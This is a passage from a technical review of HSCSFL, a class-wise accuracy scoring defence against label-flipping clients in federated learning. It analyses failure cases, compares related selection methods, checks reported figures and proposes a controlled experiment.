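$$r_m\,(a_{\text{honest},m} - a_{\text{flipper},m}) > \sum_{c \ne m} r_c\,(a_{\text{flipper},c} - a_{\text{honest},c})$$

The left side is the flipper's loss on the attacked class, and the right side is its advantage on all the others. Li and colleagues' three-class example doesn't fit their premise, since client 4 is 32 points better than client 1 on class 3. Their skewed experiments don't fit it either, because the five attackers share a mix of digits that no honest client has.

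The score can still rank clients correctly in such cases. In the earlier example, a flipper with 0% accuracy on 5s and 90% on the other digits had higher overall accuracy than an honest client with 98% on 0s and 1s and 70% on the rest. If the attack has reduced the global model's accuracy on 5s to 20% and left the other digits at 90%, the risks are 0.8 for 5s and 0.1 for each other digit. The honest client then scores 1.25 and the flipper 0.81.

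### What if the server does not know how many clients are malicious?

Suppose five of 20 clients flip labels and have the five lowest scores. A server configured for five attackers keeps only the 15 honest clients. If it is configured for two, it keeps 18 clients, including three flippers. If it is configured for eight, it keeps 12 and discards the three lowest-scoring honest clients along with the flippers. When no client is malicious, a server that always keeps 15 discards five honest clients in every round. On skewed data, those five may be the only clients that hold a particular class.

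*FedGreed* (2025), which judges clients by their loss, reports robustness to label flipping on strongly skewed data with up to 80% of clients malicious, and even when a round has only one honest client. HSCSFL could exclude that many attackers only if the server knew to keep no more than the top-scoring fifth of clients. Li and colleagues leave handling an unknown number of attackers to future work. The server could look for a gap in the scores instead of keeping a fixed share of clients, but honest clients with skewed data can also create gaps.

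### What if the reference data contain false labels?

Li and colleagues argue that if the false labels affect only classes that nobody attacks, honest and malicious clients gain or lose about the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. This again assumes that the two groups are equally accurate on those classes. If the false labels affect the attacked class, malicious clients may score higher than honest ones. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the server prepares and guards the data.

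The risk weights can make such errors worse. Suppose the server has 300 reference images of each digit, but half of its 5s are labeled 8. Honest models classify 90% of every digit correctly and never classify a 5 as an 8. The flippers' models are the same except that they classify 90% of the 5s as 8s and none as 5s. The attack has not yet damaged the global model, so its accuracies match those of the honest models.

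| | Labelled 5 (150 images) | Labelled 8 (450 images) | Score from these two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.1 | 0.4 | |
| Honest client | 90% | 60% | 0.33 |
| Flipper | 0% | 90% | 0.36 |

The mislabelled images lower the global model's measured accuracy on 8s to 60%. The server treats the low accuracy as a sign of attack, gives the 8s four times the weight of the 5s, and ranks the flippers first. This happens once about 40% of the 5s carry the wrong label. Without the weights, the honest clients would still rank first by a wide margin.

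### An honest client that lacks a class

The honest score can also fail with clean reference data and a known number of attackers. Return to the three-class example and add an honest client that has no examples of class 1. Its model reaches 95% on classes 2 and 3 but only 10% on class 1. Its score is

$$0.10 \times 0.76 + 0.95 \times 0.45 + 0.95 \times 0.43 = 0.91$$

The honest client's score is below the 1.09 of client 4, the suspected attacker. Overall accuracy also wrongly ranks the honest client lower, at 66.7% to 72.7%, but the risk weights widen the gap from 6 points to almost 11. To outrank client 4, the honest client would need more than 33% accuracy on a class it has never seen, and even the global model reaches only 24% on that class.

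An accuracy of 10% on a missing class is realistic. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) took a global model after 400 rounds of federated learning and measured its accuracy on each class before and after five clients each trained it locally. Accuracy rose on the classes a client had the most examples of and fell almost to zero on missing classes. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024) explains that a local model often misclassifies examples of missing and rare classes as the client's most common classes.

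When a client has no examples of class 1, all its other examples push on the output row for that class, and nothing counters them. *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning* (2021) treats this as forgetting and finds that the global model then forgets too. The problem is still a research topic of its own. *FedCC* (2026), for instance, distinguishes missing classes from minority classes, which make up at most 2% of a client's data.

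Leaving out the client without class 1 may not harm accuracy on class 1, which its update would probably have lowered. The harm is to accuracy on the other classes the client holds. *FairRFL* (Augello et al.) describes this problem for selfish clients, which craft updates to suit their own data. When such a client is left out, the global model performs poorly on data like that client's.

### Selecting clients to keep every class

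Some selection methods address the opposite concern, that training may lose a class because the server rarely picks the clients that hold it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is Shapley Value fair?*, call a client that owns all or nearly all the data of some class a Maverick. They study selection by the Shapley value, which is the average improvement in the model when a client joins a group of other clients. They argue that a Maverick's value starts below average, because its update differs so much from the others, and approaches the average later in training. Huang (2026), in *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, shows this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The Maverick's value stayed below average until round 160, although accuracy rose whenever the server selected it.

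Their alternative, FEDEMD, favours selecting clients whose class proportions are far from those of the whole federation, and weakens this preference as training goes on. It assumes that all clients report their class counts honestly. Label flipping would raise a client's chance of being selected. Suppose a client has 400 fives, 400 eights and 25 of each other digit, in a federation with balanced classes. If all classes count as equally far apart, its distance from the federation is 0.6. Relabelling its fives as eights raises the distance to 0.7, so the server is more likely to choose it early in training.

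Yang, Jarin and colleagues (2024), in *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning*, use almost the same class weights as HSCSFL for this purpose. Their method, FedMS, computes a Shapley value for each client and class on clean validation data, and weights the classes by

$$\beta_c = \frac{e^{(1 - A_c)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(1 - A_j)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much weight the weakest class gets. With the accuracies from the three-class example, class 1 gets 41% of the weight at $T = 1$ and 71% at $T = 0.2$. In HSCSFL, class 1's share of the total risk is 46%.

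HSCSFL treats low accuracy on a class as a sign of attack, whereas FedMS treats it as a sign that the class is rare. Both then favour clients that help with the class, but they measure help differently. HSCSFL uses the accuracy of the client's own model, so each class a client lacks lowers its score. FedMS uses the change in accuracy when the client's model is added to an average of other clients' models. A client that lacks a class may slightly lower the average's accuracy on it, but the only client with a class gets a large value for that class even if its own model fails on all the others.

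FedMS also requires more computation on the server. Calculating exact Shapley values means testing every possible group of clients, about a million groups for 20 clients, so Yang and colleagues approximate them. In their main tests, two of the 50 clients were Mavericks, each the only client with data from a particular class, and the server selected five clients per round. On MNIST, FedMS made use of the Mavericks' data, while three other selection methods, including random selection, did about as well without the Mavericks as with them. None of the clients was malicious, but Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could pretend to be Mavericks.

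*FLIPS* (Bhope, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) makes coverage an explicit rule. Clients send their class counts to a protected area of the server's processor, which groups clients with similar class proportions into clusters. In each round, the server picks clients from each cluster in turn. Bhope and colleagues report accuracies 17 to 20 percentage points higher than those of other selection methods, with 20% to 60% less communication. They note that clients could lie about their labels to get into a smaller cluster. For example, with 20 places per round and ten clusters, each cluster gets two places, so a client in a cluster of four would take part in every second round, but one in a cluster of 40 only in every twentieth.

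*Robust federated learning client selection with combinatorial class representations and data augmentation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes Grace, a method intended to provide both coverage and security. Clients clean their local models, then extract a representation of each class. The server selects clients by how these representations combine, to exclude attackers and include clients with unusual data. The reported gain in defence of more than 50% over earlier methods is for backdoors.

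*LiBRA* (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, 2026) builds a class-wise profile of each client without any clean data. Each client starts from random inputs and adjusts them until its own model gives them high scores for a chosen class. It then reports the model's average logits for each class's inputs, which is 100 numbers for ten classes. The server applies Krum or a related rule to these profiles instead of to the updates. In tests with backdoors and label manipulation, this resisted every attack that the original rules resisted. However, all the clients had IID data. On skewed data, Krum would probably also exclude honest clients with unusual profiles, because it favors typical ones.

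| Method | What the server uses | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|
| HSCSFL | Class accuracies on clean data | Label flipping, skewed data |
| FEDEMD | Reported class counts | None, assumes honest clients |
| FedMS | Class-wise Shapley values on clean data | None |
| FLIPS | Reported class counts | None, tests cover convergence and slow clients |
| Grace | Class representations from clients | Backdoors |
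| LiBRA | Logit profiles from clients | Backdoors and label manipulation, IID data |

The methods designed to keep rare classes have no published test here against label flipping on skewed data. HSCSFL has such a test, but it has no rule that protects rare classes.

### Comparing clients with similar data

One could group clients by their class proportions, as FLIPS does, and apply the honest score within each group. The client without class 1 would then compete only with other clients that lack it, and every group would keep some of its members.

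Attackers can defeat this if they make up most or all of a group. In Li and colleagues' skewed experiments, they made up an entire group of five, so a server that kept at least three clients from every group would always include at least three of the five attackers that plain averaging would include. When attackers are the only members of their group, protecting unusual groups conflicts with excluding unusual attackers.

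Flipping can also put a client in the wrong group. If a client relabels all its 5s as 8s, the server would compare it with honest clients that have no 5s and many 8s. Those honest clients' models would also have close to zero accuracy on 5s, and might also classify most of them as 8s. Class-wise accuracy on clean data therefore cannot distinguish a client that flips all its source-class labels from an honest client that lacks the source class.

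Shorter local training might help distinguish the honest client from the flipper. If the global model is good, correctly labelled images of other digits barely change the output row for 5 at each step, while relabelled 5s change it a lot. After one or a few steps, the honest client's model should still recognise most 5s, while the flipper's should already be getting worse. This difference could appear in the loss on the reference 5s before it appears in the accuracy. Shorter training would require more rounds of communication, and the idea needs to be tested in experiments.

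### When the attacked class recovers

If HSCSFL excludes the flippers, accuracy on the attacked class recovers, and the class loses the risk weight that kept them out. The next table shows three clients from the previous examples as the global model's accuracy on 5s rises and its accuracy on the other digits stays at 90%.

| Global accuracy on 5s | Honest, balanced data | Honest, favours 0 and 1 | Flips its 5s |
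|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.53 | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 1.17 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 82% | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The flipper's score stays the same whatever the risk, because it gets no credit for 5s. The honest clients' scores fall as the risk falls. When accuracy on 5s is above 82%, the flipper scores higher than the honest client with skewed data, and a server that keeps two of the three clients replaces that client with the flipper. Accuracy on 5s then falls, the risk rises, and the server excludes the flipper again. This cycle could not start if the clients had exactly equal accuracies on the other digits, because the flipper would then score lower than the honest clients at any positive risk.

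The harm from the cycle depends on how much damage one round does. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, the attackers got into only two rounds. To guard against an attack in the last round, the server can test the averaged model on its reference data and keep an earlier model if accuracy on any class has collapsed.

Honest clients that hold a rare class go through the same cycle. Suppose one client holds only 9s and recognises 98% of them but nothing else. Its competitors have no 9s, and both they and the global model reach 90% on every other digit. The competitors score 0.81. The client with the 9s scores higher only when the risk of class 9 exceeds 0.83, meaning the global model's accuracy on 9s has fallen below 17%. The server therefore readmits the client only after the global model has lost most of its accuracy on 9s, and drops it again once that accuracy begins to recover.

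Scoring over several rounds would slow these swings. FedMS keeps a running value for each client and class, equal to 60% of the old value plus 40% of the new one. If HSCSFL averaged its risks in the same way, and accuracy on 5s jumped from 20% back to 90%, their risk would fall from 0.80 to 0.52, 0.35, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.15 over five rounds. The flipper would overtake the skewed client in the fifth round instead of the first.

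If the server kept a longer record of each client's accuracy on the attacked class, it would exclude the flipper for longer and average out measurement noise. This would not help the client that lacks class 1, because its accuracy on that class is low in every round. The server would treat that client as a persistent attacker.

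## How class-wise selection performed in experiments

All the published evidence for HSCSFL comes from one 2023 preprint by Li and colleagues. The computer-science bibliography dblp listed the paper only as a preprint in August 2024. The current version of *AntiFLipper*, which cites work from 2026, also cites it as a preprint and does not include HSCSFL among the eight defences it tests. No independent replication has turned up, nor has any 2025 or 2026 study that compares HSCSFL with another method or tests a similar class-wise accuracy score against label flipping.

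### Accuracy with five attackers among 20 clients

Li and colleagues used three attacks. On MNIST, the attackers relabelled 5s as 8s. On Fashion-MNIST, they relabelled sandals as bags in one attack, and both T-shirts and trousers as bags in the other. The table compares the overall accuracy of class-wise selection after 100 rounds with the best result among Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust.

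| Attacked class | Skew | HSCSFL | Best other defence | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 0.8 | 87.2% | 73.7% (FLTrust) | 13.5 |
| Digit 5 | 0.9 | 88.3% | 72.5% (FLTrust) | 15.8 |
| Sandals | 0.8 | 76.7% | 70.5% (trimmed mean) | 6.2 |
| Sandals | 0.9 | 75.6% | 68.6% (trimmed mean) | 7.1 |
| T-shirts and trousers | 0.8 | 76.7% | 73.4% (Krum) | 3.3 |
| T-shirts and trousers | 0.9 | 77.2% | 72.7% (Krum) | 4.5 |

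The leads are much larger on the attacked class itself:

| Attacked class | Skew | HSCSFL | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 0.8 | 65% | 38% (median) |
| Digit 5 | 0.9 | 66% | 2% (median) |
| Sandals | 0.8 | 78% | 34% (median) |
| Sandals | 0.9 | 77% | 23% (median) |

When the attackers relabelled two classes, HSCSFL reached 83% to 86% accuracy on T-shirts and 91% to 92% on trousers. The preprint does not give the other defences' class accuracies for that attack.

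Li and colleagues treat plain averaging on IID data without an attack as a potential upper bound. It reached 84.5% on MNIST, 77.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 66% on Fashion-MNIST's sandal class. HSCSFL exceeded the MNIST figure by three to four points and the sandal figure by 11 to 12, although its clients had skewed data and a quarter of them were malicious, so the baseline is not a real upper bound. Plain averaging probably had not finished training after 100 rounds, in which case a method that learns faster could overtake it.

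### Where the lead comes from

On MNIST at a skew of 0.9, FLTrust's model recognised no 5s and no 8s, while HSCSFL recognised 66% of the 5s and 87% of the 8s. If each digit makes up a tenth of the test set, the 5s account for 6.6 points of HSCSFL's lead and the 8s for 8.7. More than half of the lead therefore comes from the 8s, whose labels the attack did not change. On Fashion-MNIST at the same skew, HSCSFL recognised 77% of sandals and the trimmed mean 10%, which accounts for 6.7 points of HSCSFL's 7.1-point lead. The Fashion-MNIST result is better evidence that HSCSFL stops label flipping, because nearly all of the lead comes from the attacked class.

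HSCSFL may have kept the 8s simply because it weights all the updates it selects equally. Plain averaging would have the same advantage, but Li and colleagues did not test it on skewed data.

How well plain averaging would have resisted the attack depends on how many of the 5s the attackers held. Suppose each of the four client groups favours two digits at a skew of 0.9. The attackers then hold 92% of all 5s if their group favours the 5, and less than 3% if another group does. HSCSFL's 66% accuracy on 5s makes the second case seem more likely, because in the first case excluding the attackers would leave the model very few 5s to learn from. But in the second case, plain averaging might also have withstood the attack.

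### How often the server selected attackers

Li and colleagues report for only one run how often the attackers took part in aggregation. In that run, with sandals attacked at a skew of 0.8, the attackers took part twice in 100 rounds. For other runs, they plot the difference between the honest scores of honest and malicious clients, and report that honest clients generally scored higher.

The server can keep attackers even when honest clients score higher on average. Suppose the clients in three honest groups of five each score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.4 respectively, and five attackers each score 1.5. The honest average is 1.77, but a server that keeps the 15 highest-scoring clients would keep all five attackers and discard the honest group that scored 1.4. The preprint does not report how often the server discarded honest clients, or which ones.

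The paper also does not state how many clients the server kept, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess. Because $p\%$ also stands for the share of malicious clients, a literal reading gives five clients instead of 15.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of attackers, using sandals at a skew of 0.8. The table shows accuracy on sandals.

| Attackers out of 20 | HSCSFL | Best other defence |
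|---|---|---|
| 3 (15%) | 71.1% | 53.9% (median) |
| 5 (25%) | 78.0% | 34.5% (median) |
| 7 (35%) | 74.6% | 23.9% (FLTrust) |

HSCSFL's lead grew from 17 to 51 points as the number of attackers rose, but its accuracy was lowest with the fewest attackers. The test set contains 1,000 sandals, so the choice of test images gives the difference between 71.1% and 78.0% a standard error of only about two points. The rest of the difference must come from training, such as random variation or a change in which clients the server kept. Differences of a few points on a single class therefore mean little in these experiments.

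### Figures that disagree

For the trimmed mean with five attackers at a skew of 0.8, the preprint reports an accuracy on sandals of 20% in the table of class accuracies but 0.8% in the table that varies the number of attackers. The 20% is probably correct. Fashion-MNIST's test set has 1,000 images of each class, so overall accuracy must equal the average of the ten class accuracies. With 20% for sandals, that average is 70.5%, the overall accuracy the preprint reports. With 0.8%, it would be 68.6%.

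The same check finds a likely misprint in HSCSFL's results. At a skew of 0.8 with sandals attacked, its ten class accuracies average 79.7%, but the reported overall accuracy is 76.7%. The accuracy for pullovers is listed as 94%, while no other pullover result in the table exceeds 69%. If the correct figure is 64%, the average becomes 76.7%. At a skew of 0.9, the class accuracies average 77.4%, but the reported overall accuracy is 75.6%. Rounding can't account for that gap, and no other explanation is obvious.

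The baseline for the digit 5 is 60% in one table and 57% in two others. The text also has placeholders instead of section and table references, which suggests an unfinished draft. These errors are too small to reverse HSCSFL's lead on the attacked classes, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences.

### Did the risk weights matter?

The reported class accuracies allow a rough check of how much attention the honest score paid to the attacked class. The attacked class's share of the total risk is

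$$\frac{1 - A_m}{\sum_c (1 - A_c)}$$

where $A_m$ is the global model's accuracy on that class. Ranking clients by overall accuracy would give each of the ten classes a share of 10%. The table uses the accuracies at the end of training, with pullovers corrected to 64%.

| Attacked class | Skew | Final accuracy | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 5 | 0.8 | 65% | 26% |
| Digit 5 | 0.9 | 66% | 26% |
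| Sandals | 0.8 | 78% | 9% |
| Sandals | 0.9 | 77% | 10% |
| T-shirts | 0.8 | 86% | 6% |
| T-shirts | 0.9 | 83% | 8% |
| Trousers | 0.8 | 92% | 4% |
| Trousers | 0.9 | 91% | 4% |

The risk weights emphasised the attacked class only on MNIST, where it was already the hardest digit. By the end of training on Fashion-MNIST, sandals had about the same weight as in overall accuracy, and trousers had less than half as much. HSCSFL still did well on both. The weights may have mattered earlier, when the model was less accurate or just after attackers had entered a round. But the final weights suggest that selecting clients by overall accuracy on clean data might also have excluded the attackers.

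At the end of training, shirts had the lowest accuracy of any class in three of the four Fashion-MNIST runs, and the second lowest, after pullovers, in the run with sandals attacked at a skew of 0.9. They accounted for 23% to 36% of the total risk, so the server strongly favoured clients that recognised them. Yet HSCSFL's accuracy on shirts was only 17% to 25% in the first three runs, compared with 40% in the baseline. At a skew of 0.8 with sandals attacked, it reached 23%, while Krum reached 48% and the median 43%.

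This conflicts with Li and colleagues' conclusion that HSCSFL generally leaves unattacked classes unaffected. A possible reason is that shirts look like T-shirts, pullovers and coats, so the averaged model can improve on those classes by classifying fewer images as shirts. In the run where accuracy on shirts was 17%, accuracy on coats was 93%, compared with 76% in the baseline. Selecting clients whose models recognise a weak class does not ensure that the averaged model will recognise it.

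### Limits of the design

The experiments cover only small grey images, 20 clients, one way of creating skew and one small network. Li and colleagues describe this network as a 28 × 28 dense layer followed by a ten-output softmax layer. The model is softmax regression with 7,850 parameters if the first layer only passes on the pixels, or has about 623,000 parameters if that layer has 784 units of its own. Either way, it is far smaller than the 11-million-parameter network in which Jebreel and colleagues found flipped labels hard to detect in whole updates.

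The server was also given the number of malicious clients and 3,000 clean images, as many as an average client holds if all 60,000 images are divided among the clients. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean use no clean data, so the comparison with them partly reflects the value of having it.

With that much clean data, the server could also train a model by itself. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 100 clean MNIST images reached 79% accuracy, although with a different network. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the reference data alone, so it is unclear how much the clients added to HSCSFL's 87% to 88% accuracy.

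Li and colleagues report each result as a single figure, with no repeated runs or error bars. A single run of a weak defence can be misleading. When Shrestha and Joshi ran their MNIST experiments five times, the trimmed mean's final accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points at α = 0.5 and 10 points at α = 0.1. Some of that variation came from their server picking ten of 50 clients at random in each round, and Li and colleagues' experiments would not have this source of variation if all 20 of their clients took part every time.

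### Tests of other validation scores

The closest published test of the choices behind HSCSFL predates it by a few months. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, also score updates class by class, but they use the loss instead of accuracy, and clients instead of the server supply the validation data. For each class $c$, a validator calculates how much a candidate model $E$ lowers the loss compared with the previous global model $G$:

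$$\ell_c = \text{average over examples of class } c \text{ of } \bigl[L(G) - L(E)\bigr]$$

The server averages the validators' reports, takes the smallest $\ell_c$ as the model's score, and keeps the higher-scoring half of the models. It then clips and averages the corresponding client updates. The next table uses illustrative numbers to show why the smallest value can work better than the mean. A positive number means the loss fell.

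| Client's model | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Mean | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, balanced data | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flips class 1 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 | −0.20 |
| Honest, lacks class 1 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.30 |

Ranking clients by the mean puts the flipper above the honest client with balanced data. Ranking them by the smallest value reverses that order, but it also puts the honest client without class 1 last. Kabir and colleagues reduce this problem by scoring mixtures of client updates. In one version of their method, each mixture is 25% a client's own update and 75% a weighted average of similar updates from other clients.

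The experiments tested these choices on CIFAR-10 against targeted label flipping, with 40% of clients malicious by default, and measured accuracy on the source class.

| Comparison | Alternative | FLShield's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or loss for each class | 25.3% (accuracy) | 88.7% (loss) |
| Mean or smallest class-wise loss change | 73.0% (mean) | 83.6% (smallest) |

The second comparison supports giving extra weight to the class on which a model does worst, rather than weighting all classes equally. It does not test HSCSFL's weights, which depend on the global model and are the same for every client.

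The first comparison is evidence against HSCSFL, which also relies on class-wise accuracy. Accuracy misses small changes. If a model's probability for the correct class falls from 90% to 60%, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the prediction stays correct. Mixing updates makes such changes more common, so accuracy may work better in HSCSFL, which scores each client's model separately. But Kabir and colleagues report that their own defence failed when they scored clients' models without mixing.

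The table lists two values for FLShield's choice, 88.7% and 83.6%, although both comparisons used the same dataset, attack and version of the method. This five-point gap is a rough indication of how much results vary between runs. It is small compared with the first difference but about half the size of the second.

Kabir and colleagues also found that class-wise scores depend little on which client validates. They gave each client half of its data from one class on Fashion-MNIST and compared the validators' reports. The average distance between reports was 0.0126 for pairs of validators with the same main class and 0.0128 for pairs with different ones. When each validator instead reported a single figure over all its data, the reports depended on its main class. Using clients as validators avoids the need for clean data on the server, but malicious validators can lie. In a test with such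 validators, accuracy on the source class fell to 15.7% without a step that discards outlying reports.

Other experiments suggest that measuring overall accuracy is enough to defend against crude attacks. One of Shrestha and Joshi's methods weights each client's update only by its effect on overall accuracy in the current round, compared with other clients' updates. When a fifth of clients relabelled every class, this method reached 98.4% accuracy at α = 0.5 and 96.5% at α = 0.1, far above plain averaging.

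Partial flipping is harder to detect from overall accuracy. In *BRFID*, a client that flipped 20% of its labels lowered its own overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. This result comes from a single run that used decision trees instead of neural networks. If risk weights have an advantage over overall accuracy, it should appear against attacks that change only a few labels or one class.

### An experiment to isolate the risk weights

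The essential comparison is between two servers that keep the same number of clients and average their updates in the same way. One ranks clients by overall accuracy on the reference data, the other by the honest score. Three further versions would help explain the result:

| Server's choice, with five attackers out of 20 | What it adds |
|---|---|
| All 20 clients | Shows whether selection helps at all |
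| 15 clients at random | Shows the effect of using fewer clients |
| Top 15 by overall accuracy | Baseline for the risk weights |
| Top 15 by honest score | HSCSFL |
| The 15 honest clients | Shows what perfect detection would achieve |

The attackers should be spread across the client groups, so that each attacker shares a group with honest clients that have similar data. The experiment should also include runs in which the same five clients keep their correct labels, to show how often each score excludes honest clients.

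The choice of attacked class also matters. On Fashion-MNIST, the weights should help most when attackers relabel shirts, which the model already classifies badly, and could do harm when attackers relabel trousers. Testing both classes, with some or all of the labels flipped, would show whether the advantage extends beyond classes that the model classifies badly from the start. The results should include the accuracy on every class, the attack success rate, and the number of rounds in which the server kept each client.

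Each version should run several times with the same data split, attackers, starting model and order of training batches, as in Shrestha and Joshi's design. Five repetitions are too few for the exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results by rank, because even five wins out of five give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625. Six wins out of six would give 0.031.

If the server has saved each client's class accuracies, it can first compare the two rankings without new training by calculating both for every round and counting how often they would select different clients. If the selections almost never differ, the risk weights add little in that setting. If they often differ, full training runs are needed to determine which ranking is better, because the clients selected in one round change the global model and therefore the risks in the next.
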